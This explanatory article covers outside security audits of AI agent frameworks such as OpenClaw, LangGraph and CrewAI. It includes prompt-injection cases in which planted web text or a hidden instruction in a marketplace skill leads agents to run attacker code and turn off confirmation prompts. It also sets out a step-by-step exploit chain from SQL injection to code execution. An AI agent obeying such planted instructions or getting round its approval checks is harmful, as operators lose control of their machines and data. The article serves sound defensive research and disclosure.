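# Security audits of AI agent ecosystems by outside researchers: methods, disclosure and the limits of developers' threat models

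## What is an agent ecosystem, and who audits it from outside?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model can take actions as well as write. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called an agent framework, supplies it with messages, stored notes and tools such as a web browser or a command line, and carries out the tool requests that the model writes. An agent ecosystem is the framework together with the machines it runs on, the services it uses and the add-ons that other people publish for it.

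An agent's operator is the person who installs and configures it. The agent works with the operator's authority, so it can open any files, mailboxes and accounts the operator has connected. Anyone who gains control of the agent gets the same access. A security audit is a search for ways to gain that control or to read data without permission. An outside audit is one carried out by people who did not build the system.

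### OpenClaw

Much of this work has focused on OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that runs on the operator's own laptop or rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's version history. It began on 24 November as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, became CLAWDIS on 3 December and took the name Clawdbot only in January 2026. Anthropic then objected to the name's similarity to that of its chatbot Claude, and the program became Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) mistakenly states that Steinberger released it as Clawdbot.

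According to the announcement of its last renaming, OpenClaw had over 100,000 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like. By 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), which also ranks OpenClaw as the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars measure attention rather than installations, but attention attracts auditors. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and an OpenClaw Foundation now publishes the releases.

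### One message, from chat to command

Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw into seven components: the channel system, the gateway, plug-ins and skills, the agent runtime, memory, the model provider and local execution. An operator might, for example, use Telegram to ask OpenClaw to find last month's electricity bill on their laptop and tell them the total.

The channel system receives the message through adapters, one for each chat platform. The Telegram adapter checks the sender against a list of people the operator has approved. Under the policy described in OpenClaw's *Pairing*, an unknown sender gets a short code, and the software does not process the message until the operator approves. The adapter then works out a session key, which identifies the conversation the message belongs to, and passes the message to the gateway.

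The gateway is a long-running process through which the other components communicate. Each machine runs one gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* explains that, by default, it listens at an address that only programs on that machine can reach. Phone apps, command-line tools and other devices also connect to the gateway, which has a separate check for them. Callers normally present a token or password, and a new device needs approval, although the gateway can automatically approve direct connections from its own machine. OpenClaw therefore checks people and programs separately, and a flaw in either check can let an attacker through.

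Next, the agent runtime combines OpenClaw's basic instructions, the text of the installed skills, standing background files and the conversation so far (OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the full sequence). All of this goes to the model provider along with the new message. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* stresses that the model has no information about earlier conversations or its own tools unless the software supplies it.

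The model answers with either a reply or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a named tool with given inputs. For the bill, the call might be for a command that searches the documents folder. The runtime intercepts the call, handles simple jobs such as reading a file itself, and sends commands through the gateway to the local execution process on the operator's machine. That process can check the command against a list of permitted ones, ask the operator for approval, and run the command inside a container, which limits its access to the rest of the machine. Operators have to choose some of these limits themselves, because in the default set-up for a single trusted operator, commands run directly on the machine without an approval prompt, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*.

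The command's output goes back into the text that the model reads. The model may call another tool before it writes an answer, which returns to Telegram. The runtime saves the exchange, and the next request starts from it.

### Where strangers get in

Everything in that example came from the operator except the bill, which someone else wrote and which reached the model by the same path as everything else it reads. Emails, web pages and group chat messages also bring in strangers' text. Skills, the packages of written instructions and scripts that operators install from OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, bring in strangers' code. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that the runtime treats a loaded skill as a source of instructions as trusted as the operator. Network traffic comes in wherever the gateway or a chat adapter accepts connections.

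Audits therefore cover three layers: the framework's code, the infrastructure people run it on, and the marketplace. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated cases from all three layers within weeks of OpenClaw's rise.

In the code case, a victim opened a link to a malicious web page, which used the victim's browser to send requests to the gateway. The page changed the agent's settings so that it no longer asked for confirmation, then ran commands on the machine outside the container. Restricting the gateway to a local-only address didn't prevent this, because the victim's browser runs on the same machine. In the infrastructure case, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services from a configuration file, and gained full control inside the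 container by typing requests into the agent's chat window. In the marketplace case, researchers demonstrated an attack by publishing a skill with a hidden instruction that led the agent to run their code. They used weaknesses in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour.

Each layer needs a different fix, made by a different party. Developers can fix the code once for everyone who updates. An exposed server stays exposed until its operator closes it. A malicious skill stays available until the marketplace removes it, and even then copies remain on the machines of people who installed it. The *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026), by the security company CertiK, reviews all three layers up to March 2026 and rates careless deployment as at least as great a risk as faulty code.

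### Basic security terms

A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, who might attack it and how, and what is assumed to be safe. OpenClaw publishes a short one. It notes that the assistant can run any command and send messages to anyone, and it lists the people who message the assistant as possible attackers. Its defences, in order, are to decide who may talk to the agent, decide where it may act, and "assume the model can be manipulated". Anyone who can edit the configuration files on the gateway's machine counts as a trusted operator, so an attack that begins with editing those files falls outside the threat model.

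A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties that are trusted to different degrees. OpenClaw draws one boundary around each gateway, and everyone who can message an agent with tools can use those tools. If a company lets customers message the same agent as its staff, both groups are inside the boundary.

The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can send something in or take something out. An operator who connects Discord to an agent that previously answered only on Telegram enlarges it, because a second adapter now has to distinguish approved senders from strangers. Suwansathit and colleagues count ten kinds of surface in OpenClaw, from the chat adapters to the messages agents send one another.

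Prompt injection gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions by placing them in text that the agent reads as data. In another case that MITRE investigated, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control the model. An agent that read the page ran a script that added further instructions to the agent's later prompts, which let the attacker keep sending it commands.

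When a researcher reports a flaw, it is recorded in an advisory, which describes one vulnerability, its severity and its fix. On GitHub an advisory may be private, published or closed. One advisory listed by the security company Corgea concerns installations where an intermediary program on the same machine vouches for callers. In these installations, OpenClaw could accept a forged identity from another local program. The flaw is numbered CVE-2026-53832. A CVE is a public identifier for a single vulnerability, so defenders who use different tools can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE records usually link to the evidence. One in the GCVE database, for example, links to OpenClaw's advisory and to the code change that fixed the problem.

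Corgea gives the forged-identity flaw a score of 7.7 on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 that combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much damage would follow. That counts as high, while another entry on the same list scores 3.7, which counts as low. Some entries duplicate others and some show no CVE number, so the count of OpenClaw's several hundred advisories will not match the count of its CVEs.

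### Auditing a system and testing a model

An audit of a system checks whether the software enforces a rule, for instance whether the gateway turns away a caller who has no token. The result does not depend on which model the operator has chosen, another person can reproduce it, and a patch can fix any failure it finds. A test of a model's behaviour examines what the model does when somebody tries to mislead it. The result may change with the model and the wording, and even from one run to the next.

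The best-known behavioural test of OpenClaw is *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), in which twenty researchers attacked six agents over two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objected on OpenClaw's blog that the team had disabled guardrails, allowed broad use of the command line and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". If he is right about the set-up, the paper is weak evidence about a default installation, but it is still evidence of what such agents do when operators remove the limits, as some will.

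Many attacks depend on both the model's behaviour and the design of the system around it. In the HiddenLayer case, the model followed instructions from a web page, which is a matter of behaviour. But the system also allowed a web page to imitate the framework's control markers, and a script to write to the files from which OpenClaw builds later prompts. Developers can change both of these system properties without changing the model.

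### Who the outside auditors are

OpenClaw's code is public, so any outsider can read it and attack a private copy. Auditors differ in what else they can see, who pays them and who decides what they may publish.

University groups mostly work from public material. Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, built their study by reviewing existing advisories and comparing the code before and after fixes. Academic auditors rely on salaries and research grants, and the projects they audit cannot veto their papers.

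Security companies generally pay for uninvited audits themselves and get publicity in return. Fort's headline, *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, is an example of that publicity. These companies can afford wide surveys. The Chinese company 360 examined OpenClaw and ten products derived from it, and its *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* lists the 23 vulnerabilities it confirmed. A company also chooses which findings to publish and how alarming to make them sound.

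Researchers working alone have the same public access and are often unpaid. OpenClaw asks them to report by email and to publish nothing until a fix is out, and it offers them credit. They can also join a project they have examined. Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security firm Dvuln, demonstrated weaknesses in OpenClaw as an outsider and had become its security adviser by mid-February 2026, according to the blogger jcmunera.

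Commissioned testers work by agreement with the developers. The main example is Patch the Planet, an OpenAI-sponsored programme in which the security company Trail of Bits examines open-source projects with the help of AI models. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the testers start each engagement by talking to the project's maintainers, check every finding before reporting it, help write the fix and coordinate publication. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that the teams proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week. Commissioned testers also learn things that the code does not show. One maintainer, in a comment Trail of Bits published, valued the opening conversation because it let the project explain its past reviews and point to the code that had received least attention.

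OpenClaw went through the programme in 2026. The testers confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a news digest's summary of the project's own account. The testers get closer access but give up some independence. Disclosure goes through the project, and in this case the sponsor, OpenAI, also employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw.

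## How do researchers audit the code of an agent framework?

An auditor who has the source code usually begins by mapping where outside data enters and where it could do damage. The auditor then compares parallel routes for missing checks, sends requests that the user interface would never produce, and looks for bugs similar to those the developers have just fixed. Finally, the auditor reproduces each finding and checks whether several small flaws can combine into a serious one.

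*What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* (Lusk, 2025) describes a month spent on most of these tasks. Christopher Lusk came from vulnerability management, was fairly new to security research, and chose agent frameworks because few researchers had looked at them. The account's April 2025 date can't be right, because one of the nine frameworks is OpenClaw, which Steinberger started that November.

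### Mapping entry points and data flows

Auditors begin by mapping every place where outside data enters the code. These include chat adapters, web addresses that accept requests, imported workflow files, documents the agent reads and state saved from earlier sessions. Auditors then trace the data from each entry point to operations that could do harm, such as running a command, opening a file, building a database query or fetching a web page. They look for inputs that can reach one of these operations without passing an adequate check.

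In Veracode's *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, a long-serving reviewer for the security conference Black Hat recommends asking where untrusted data comes in, what authority each component has, which boundary controls a sensitive operation, and how anyone knows that the control worked. The reviewer finds that these questions hardly change between technologies. An agent tends to have broad authority, though, because the framework can use everything the operator has connected.

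The map must also cover libraries that the framework's developers didn't write. Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point gave an example in Nexus Podcast's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. CrewAI, an open-source framework for teams of agents, extracted text from PDF files with a single, harmless-looking call to a library function. The function also processed images, fonts, compressed data and embedded actions, and it relied on an old parser with a known type of weakness. Anyone who could get an agent to read a document could therefore attack the parser. Tal doubted that CrewAI's developers knew how much the function did.

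### Comparing parallel paths

Lusk's main technique is one he calls consistency auditing. The auditor picks one security check, such as the test that a file name stays inside a permitted folder, lists every route by which the same data can reach the same operation, and looks for the check on each route. Most of Lusk's findings, few of which involved faulty logic, were checks present on one route but missing from a parallel one. In one group of cases, a framework's blocklist covered some of the places where the framework kept credentials but left out others of the same kind.

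Agent frameworks have many parallel routes. For instance, each of OpenClaw's chat adapters needs its own check on senders. Fort lists a case in which the Twitch adapter had a setting for approved senders but did not enforce it. An auditor can find such a gap without unusual skill by reading all the adapters and comparing how they use their lists of approved senders.

The technique works only if the developers wrote the check on at least one route. If no route has it, the auditor has nothing to compare and has to work out from the map alone that a check should exist.

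### Going underneath the user interface

Many frameworks let people build agents in a visual editor that offers only certain components, or in a form that rejects malformed web addresses. Lusk repeatedly found that the engine underneath did not apply the same limits. An attacker who sent a request directly to the engine's programming interface, or imported a handwritten workflow file, could make it run things the editor would not have allowed. Lusk calls this an abstraction bypass. Web developers had the same problem about twenty years ago, when they learned that checks in the browser do not protect the server.

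To test whether the engine enforces the editor's restrictions, an auditor sends inputs that the editor forbids directly to the engine and records which ones it accepts. Agents give auditors another reason to run this test, because a language model also sends requests to the engine without using the editor. Text planted in a document may lead the model to produce a request that no user could have entered in the editor, so an attacker may not need direct access to the programming interface.

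### Looking for variants of fixed bugs

A published fix shows what kind of mistake the developers made. Developers often fix a mistake only where it was reported and miss it elsewhere in the code. Lusk reviewed OpenClaw's security fixes and looked for places where the same mistakes remained, which led to two of his OpenClaw findings.

LangGraph is an open-source framework from the company LangChain for agents that keep their state between steps. It stores the state as bytes and later rebuilds the original objects from them, a step called deserialization. This step is dangerous when the stored bytes can determine which code the program runs as it rebuilds the objects.

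LangChain fixed a flaw of this kind in version 3.0 of its checkpoint library, according to OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software. The flaw affected state saved in JSON, a common text format. Version 4.0.0 fixed the same weakness in the cache (OSV's *CVE-2026-27794*). Version 4.0.1 dealt with it in msgpack, the compact binary format that LangGraph uses by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* describes a further restriction on the JSON route.

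Even a careful auditor can misjudge a variant. Yarden Porat of Check Point, who reported the msgpack flaw, sets the JSON route aside in *From SQLi to RCE* (2026) as one that does not lead to code execution. But the further advisory, which appears to concern the same route, lists code execution as a possible result for an attacker who can write to the store.

### Reproducing a finding

Lusk reproduced every finding at least three times and wrote a proof of concept, a small program that demonstrates the flaw, for the maintainers to run. They can run it again after the repair to check whether the flaw is gone.

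Some of Lusk's proofs of concept needed revision, and some findings turned out to be behaviour the developers had documented. LangGraph's team closed one of his reports as "by design", and he came to understand their reasons. Reproducing a finding shows how the code behaves, but the auditor and the developers may still disagree about whether it should behave that way.

Automatic scanning comes much earlier in the process. Lusk built a scanner with 46 rules and ran it over 1,139 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A match with a rule only marks code for somebody to read, and Lusk gives no count of confirmed flaws from that scan.

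### Lusk's results

Lusk filed 18 advisories. Developers accepted and patched six and closed two as disputed or intended, while seven were still under a disclosure timeline. He does not account for the other three. Because he withheld details of the unresolved reports, nobody else can yet check how well they fit his general pattern.

The most common bug was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal addresses that the attacker can't reach directly, followed by gaps in authorization. The rest included path traversal (file names that lead out of the permitted folder), internal test addresses that required no login, unsafe deserialization, weak cryptography and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of two operations). These types of bug also occur in software that doesn't use AI.

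Lusk found nothing in two of the nine frameworks, CrewAI and IronClaw. His CrewAI result looks doubtful because, according to SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking*, Porat found four flaws in that framework that an attacker could combine to run code. One was in the tool that runs Python code for an agent, which normally works inside a container but switched to a weaker sandbox when it couldn't reach the container software. Cullen (2026), writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports, records that the center notified CrewAI on 5 January 2026 and that there was no complete patch for all the flaws at the time of writing. Lusk's method tends to find missing checks on parallel routes, and an auditor using it could easily overlook a fallback that happens only when the container software is unavailable.

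IronClaw is a rewrite of OpenClaw's architecture in the programming language Rust. Lusk found several bugs in OpenClaw, which is written in TypeScript, and none of that kind in IronClaw, and he credits the choice of language. Rust prevents many memory errors, and its strict types can make some checks harder to forget. But a Rust program can compile without an authorization check, and most of the bugs Lusk found were missing checks. IronClaw's developers could also have learned from OpenClaw's published mistakes, and a single rewrite is not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the language.

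### Chaining two flaws in LangGraph

Porat's study of LangGraph shows how two flaws can combine. An agent on a long task has to be able to stop and resume, so LangGraph's checkpointer saves the agent's state to a database after each step. An application can look up earlier states with get_state_history() and narrow the search with a filter, for instance to states where "user_id" is "alice".

The checkpointer can store its data in SQLite, a single-file database. LangGraph passed the filter's value to SQLite separately from the query, so that SQLite would treat it as data whatever it contained, but it pasted the field name directly into the query text. If an application let users choose the field name, an attacker could put database commands there and change what the query did. This SQL injection vulnerability is tracked as CVE-2025-67644.

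The injection alone let an attacker read saved states that the filter should have hidden, including other users' conversations, but it did not let them run programs on the server. LangChain's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), gives it a high CVSS score of 7.3. LangChain added that in some applications the injection might give an attacker no new privileges, because people who can choose any field name probably already have legitimate access to the database.

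The msgpack flaw, CVE-2026-28277, let anyone who could supply the bytes of a checkpoint run commands on the server. Msgpack has no standard way to store many kinds of Python object, so LangGraph added its own. The saved bytes could specify a function and an input, and the loader would call the function with that input. LangGraph did not restrict the choice to harmless functions.

Those bytes normally come from LangGraph's own database, which outsiders can't write to. LangChain's advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), therefore rates the flaw as moderate and describes it as something an attacker might use after a break-in. LangChain wrote that the victim already has a serious incident at that stage.

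Porat found that the injection could supply the bytes. The chain works like this:

1. The attacker sends a history request with a specially written field name in the filter.
2. The injected text makes SQLite add an invented row to its results. The row exists only in the answer to that query, and SQLite never stores it.
3. LangGraph treats the row as a saved checkpoint and passes its contents to the loader.
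4. The loader calls the function that the attacker named, and the attacker's command runs on the server.

The advisory listed permission to write to the database as a condition of the attack, but the chain doesn't require it because the forged record comes back as a search result. In March 2026, after publishing fixes for the injections, LangChain also wrote that it knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. That was reasonable for people who had installed the fixes, but it did not hold for an exposed application still running the old SQLite component.

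The severity scores also miss how flaws combine, because each score covers a single flaw. The injection's score assumes that the attacker has local access and that the attack doesn't affect the system's availability. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives the msgpack flaw 6.8, assuming the attacker is on a neighbouring network and already has high privileges. Neither score describes an outsider who takes over a server with one request to a web application.

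| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Effect without the other flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite injection, CVE-2025-67644 | Field names in a history filter | Reads saved states it should not | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| Unsafe msgpack loading, CVE-2026-28277 | The bytes of a checkpoint | Runs commands, but only after other access | langgraph 1.0.10 |
| Redis injection, CVE-2026-27022 | Field names in a history filter | Changes the database query | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |

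An outsider could use the chain only if the team ran LangGraph itself with the SQLite checkpointer, and its application offered the history function to users and let them choose the filter's field names. Porat found the same kind of injection in the checkpointer for Redis, another database, although his worked example of the chain uses SQLite. LangChain's hosted service runs on a third database, PostgreSQL, and was not vulnerable. Check Point adds that self-hosted LangGraph comes without a login check, so it is open to anyone who can reach the server unless the team adds access control.

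These accounts don't include an estimate of how many applications met all the conditions. Porat reports that LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but one company's automated build system can download a package thousands of times, and most applications have no reason to let users choose field names.

The SQLite update removes the injection, and with it the chain. The msgpack update adds a strict mode in which the loader accepts only approved types, but operators have to turn it on. According to LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules*, the loader by default logs a warning about an unregistered type and then loads it anyway. LangChain also warns in its reference pages that an attacker who can write directly to the checkpoint database may be able to run code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) states that no patch is public, which conflicts with the fixed version listed in LangChain's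 advisory.

Check Point concludes from the case that "Individual bugs get caught. Chains get missed." The first claim fits the facts well, since Porat acknowledges that other researchers independently found both flaws in late 2025. The second is plausible, but one case isn't enough to tell how often chains are missed, and Check Point sells the kind of testing it recommends here.

### Check Point's eleven findings

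The LangGraph work was part of a wider study that Porat and Tal presented at Black Hat in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (morphic, 2026) counts eleven disclosed vulnerabilities across LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. Tal later spoke of 21 findings and 12 CVEs. His count includes work on the internet company Cloudflare, but the totals are still hard to match because the flaws in Microsoft's and Google's frameworks had no CVE numbers.

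Unsafe deserialization came up repeatedly. Besides LangGraph, the researchers found it in LangChain, the older framework on which LangGraph builds. Porat published the LangChain flaw under the name LangGrinch. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a special key, and an attacker could steer a model into writing a structured answer that contained the same key (SiliconANGLE, 2025). LangChain did not neutralise the key when it saved the answer, so on reloading it treated the attacker's data as one of its own trusted objects.

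In Microsoft Agent Framework, one user's injected text placed harmful data in a saved checkpoint. When another user rewound a session, the framework loaded the data and the attacker's code ran on the server. Check Point reported this before the framework's general release. Tal recalled that Microsoft responded by replacing the whole method of saving state.

Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes a different type of flaw in Google's kit, a hidden assistant for developers that accepted requests without a login and could write files. If the program later imported one of these files, the code in it ran. Google at first disputed the finding, then made changes. This study also found CrewAI's outdated PDF parser. morphic and Vaughan list server-side request forgery, path traversal and use-after-free (when a program keeps using memory it has already released) as well, but don't match each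 to a framework.

Tal described most of the repairs as simple, since developers had left out a check or miscalculated something. Such familiar mistakes surprised him, but they fit his explanation that researchers had concentrated on manipulating models and mostly ignored the software around them. Others besides Check Point have found such mistakes. For example, morphic points to two flaws that Microsoft documented in Semantic Kernel, another of its agent frameworks. One let attackers run code through a data store's filter, and the other let them use an agent's tool to write files wherever they chose.

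Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same application with CrewAI and with AutoGen and ran nine attack scenarios against both versions. Most of the weaknesses appeared in both, and the researchers attributed them to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools in the application rather than to the frameworks. This conclusion differs from Check Point's, but the two studies are compatible because Unit 42 tested applications built with frameworks, while Check Point examined the frameworks themselves. The LangGraph chain required both flaws in LangGraph and an application that let users control the filter. An audit of a framework's code alone will miss many of the problems in finished agents.

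### How many of the findings need a language model?

None of these accounts lists all eleven with the route of each attack, so an exact share isn't available. The flaws they do describe, including the four that Porat reported in CrewAI's tool for running code, allow a rough estimate.

| Framework and flaw | Flaws | Part played by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, both injections and unsafe loading | 3 | None |
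| CrewAI, PDF parser | 1 | The agent opens the document, but the model need not follow any instruction in it |
| Google's kit, open developer assistant | 1 | The attacker can send requests to the assistant directly |
| LangChain, unescaped marker | 1 | The model writes the attacker's data into an answer |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, unsafe checkpoint | 1 | Injected text passes into saved state |
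| CrewAI, tool for running code | 4 | Injected instructions lead the agent to use the tool |

By this count, an attacker can exploit five of the eleven flaws without misleading a model, though the evidence only supports saying "about half". The total matches Check Point's by coincidence, since Check Point's study also covered AutoGen, which this count leaves out.

The defect itself is in ordinary code in every row of the table. The model matters because it can carry an attacker's input to that code. Tal pointed out that attackers used to need an open port or an exposed programming interface, whereas an agent accepts text from anyone its operator allows to chat with it. For LangChain, the text could be a harmless-sounding request to call a tool with certain inputs, which a filter for malicious prompts might well let through.

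Attacks delivered through a model are also harder to trace. According to Vaughan's summary of the Black Hat talk, harmful data may sit in a saved conversation until somebody restores it, pass from one agent to another as trusted output, or stay in long-term memory after a restart. The person who triggers the attack may therefore have had no contact with the attacker.

Lusk ran one experiment whose result depends on the model. He gave an agent built with LlamaIndex, a document-search framework, a collection containing one document poisoned with instructions about which tool to use. When the agent received the raw text, it chose the wrong tool in 50 to 83 per cent of trials that used explicit instructions. When the framework summarised the text first, the agent chose the wrong tool no more often than it did without the poisoned document. Lusk did not file this as a vulnerability. No single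 line of code was wrong, and a different model might have produced different rates.

### Audits carried out by AI systems

Consistency auditing is slow for a person, but the instructions are easy to state, so it suits an AI system that can read a whole codebase. In the best-documented example on OpenClaw, the security company AISLE used its system to search the code for about two weeks in early 2026. Fort, the company's chief scientist, credits the system with 15 of the 73 advisories that OpenClaw had published by mid-February. Of those 15, one was critical, with a score of 9.4, nine were high and five were moderate. The next most productive contributor had nine advisories.

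Most of the 15 flaws concerned access control. Fort observes that the affected lists and login checks all decide whether a caller is authorized, but are implemented separately. Of the ten most severe flaws, eight concerned who could reach the agent or alter its settings and connections, and an attacker could exploit these eight without deceiving the model. The critical one was in the voice-call extension, which could let in an anonymous caller. The other two concerned the filters that decide which commands an agent may run. Such filters are also weak in agents other than OpenClaw. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI could get past them in ten of the eleven coding and computer-use agents it surveyed.

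Fort calls the system autonomous and writes that AISLE used it to discover, disclose and fix the flaws, but people were also involved. The advisories he counts credit him, Joshua Rogers or Petr Šimeček as reporters or analysts. He doesn't say how many of the system's suspected flaws people rejected, or how many hours they spent checking. The 15 advisories show that the system can find real and serious bugs, but without those figures readers can't tell how often it is wrong. The 15 are a fifth of the published advisories, but not necessarily a fifth of the bugs, since nobody knows how many remain.

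The examples in this section suggest that someone has to run a suspected attack to confirm that it works in a realistic installation. LangGraph's msgpack flaw seemed hard to exploit in practice until Porat combined it with the injection, and a reviewer who had judged it alone would have ranked it too low. The examples also suggest that someone has to compare each finding with the project's documentation, because a system that searches for missing checks will report some that the developers left out on purpose. The Patch the Planet programme's opening talks with maintainers serve the same purpose.

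Repairs also take people's time. Tal is optimistic that AI systems will find and fix flaws quickly, but he thinks most important projects will need one to three years to adopt such a cycle, because a maintainer still has to give each project a good deal of attention. He had so far seen it happen in almost none of the frameworks that he and Porat audited.

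## How do researchers find weaknesses in running agents and the services behind them?

A code audit can reveal a flaw in a framework, but not how many people run the flawed version or have exposed it to the internet. To find that out, researchers have to look at running systems. They scan the internet for agents, try attacks on their own installations, and examine the online services that agents depend on.

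### How a scanner recognises an agent

An internet-wide scanner tries to connect to every public address and records which ones respond and on which port (a numbered channel for network traffic). OpenClaw's gateway normally uses port 18789. An open port doesn't identify the program behind it, so the scanner also requests a web page there and looks for distinctive features. Companies such as Censys and Shodan do this continuously and let others search the results.

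Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes a search for the control page from which operators manage the gateway, using the page titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control". The security rating company SecurityScorecard also searched for the page's favicon, the small icon shown on a browser tab. According to Techzine, the title search found 24,034 instances and the icon search found 40,214, so searching by icon instead of title raised the count by about two thirds.

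Searches by page title and by icon can both miscount. The project had adopted the name OpenClaw the day before Censys's count, but neither title in the search contains that name. The search would therefore miss any control page that had already changed its title. An icon search could pick up a derived product that kept the original icon. Neither method finds operators who connect through a service such as Cloudflare Tunnel, which gives remote access without exposing the gateway directly to the internet. Censys knew of no reliable figure for how many people do that.

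### Exposed and exploitable

An agent is exposed if it answers a stranger's request. Most of the instances Censys found answered with a page that asked for a token, and an attacker without one would need another flaw to go further. But in the infrastructure case that MITRE dates to 25 January 2026, the researcher got past the control page to stored passwords and the agent itself. A scan that counts control pages includes both kinds of installation in the same total.

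Researchers can infer a little about an installation's weaknesses from its version number. OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, so a version earlier than 2026.1.29 lacks the fixes published on 29 January. Techzine reports that most of the instances SecurityScorecard identified were running older versions.

But an attacker can't necessarily use an unpatched flaw over the network. Of the flaws Techzine lists as fixed in that release, CVE-2026-25157 is in the Mac app and depends on a malicious project path, while CVE-2026-24763 allows escape from the container where an agent runs commands. An attacker who has only found the gateway's login page can't directly use either. A third, CVE-2026-25253, requires the operator to open a link.

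This helps to explain why SecurityScorecard's own percentages vary so much. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the vulnerable share as 63 per cent, whereas SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the flagged share as 35.4 per cent. The lower figure matches a snapshot in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*, which lists 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses. The lower figure therefore seems to cover only flaws that allow remote code execution, and the 63 per cent probably includes others.

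Infosecurity Magazine also reports that SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity. That is a reason to investigate them, but it doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. Cloud companies reassign IP addresses between customers, so an address may have been linked to a breach before OpenClaw was running there.

### Comparing the counts

A Shodan search in January 2026 found nearly a thousand OpenClaw installations. Censys also counted about 1,000 at first, and its count passed 21,000 in less than a week. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives a count by the security rating company Bitsight that covers thirteen days rather than one. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that SecurityScorecard's total then more than tripled within days. The latest figure is from Censys,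 reported second-hand by longform.social.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Instances | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages recognised by title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, in Cruz | Over 30,000 | Everything observed during the period |
| About 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214 | Icon matches, at 28,663 addresses |
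| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | Internet-facing instances |
| 31 March | Censys, in longform.social | 63,070 | Instances recognised by their web responses |

A count over thirteen days will be higher than a count on any single day if some installations come and go. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances shared 28,663 addresses, so the number of machines may be closer to the lower figure. Its later total can't be compared with Censys's March count to show that exposure fell, because the two companies count differently. The two Censys figures are a better guide, and they suggest that exposure roughly tripled in two months if Censys kept its method much the same.

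The location of these instances is also uncertain. Censys found the most in the United States, followed by China and Singapore. At least 30 per cent were on Alibaba Cloud, but Censys warned that this share probably reflects what its scanners can detect.

### Did the gateway listen to the whole internet by default?

Techzine, reporting SecurityScorecard's findings, says OpenClaw automatically listened on 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections on all of a machine's network interfaces. Censys says it listened only on the loopback address, which other machines can't reach. SecurityScorecard's account would make the project responsible for exposing its users, while Censys's would make the users or their hosting arrangements responsible.

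OpenClaw's documentation agrees with Censys about ordinary installations. A change to OpenClaw's *docs* lists loopback as the default and warns operators not to expose the web interface to the public internet, because the developers have not hardened it for that. OpenClaw's current *Network exposure* page gives the same default for regular machines.

A program that listens only on loopback inside a container can't be reached even from the machine that runs the container, so the set-up script in OpenClaw's Docker guide makes the gateway listen on all the container's interfaces. A guide from when the project was called Clawdbot records the same default. The container image itself was stricter for a while. According to the note in OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, the image started on loopback "for security", and operators who used Docker's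 usual networking had to override it. The current software listens on all interfaces when it detects a container and the operator hasn't specified an interface.

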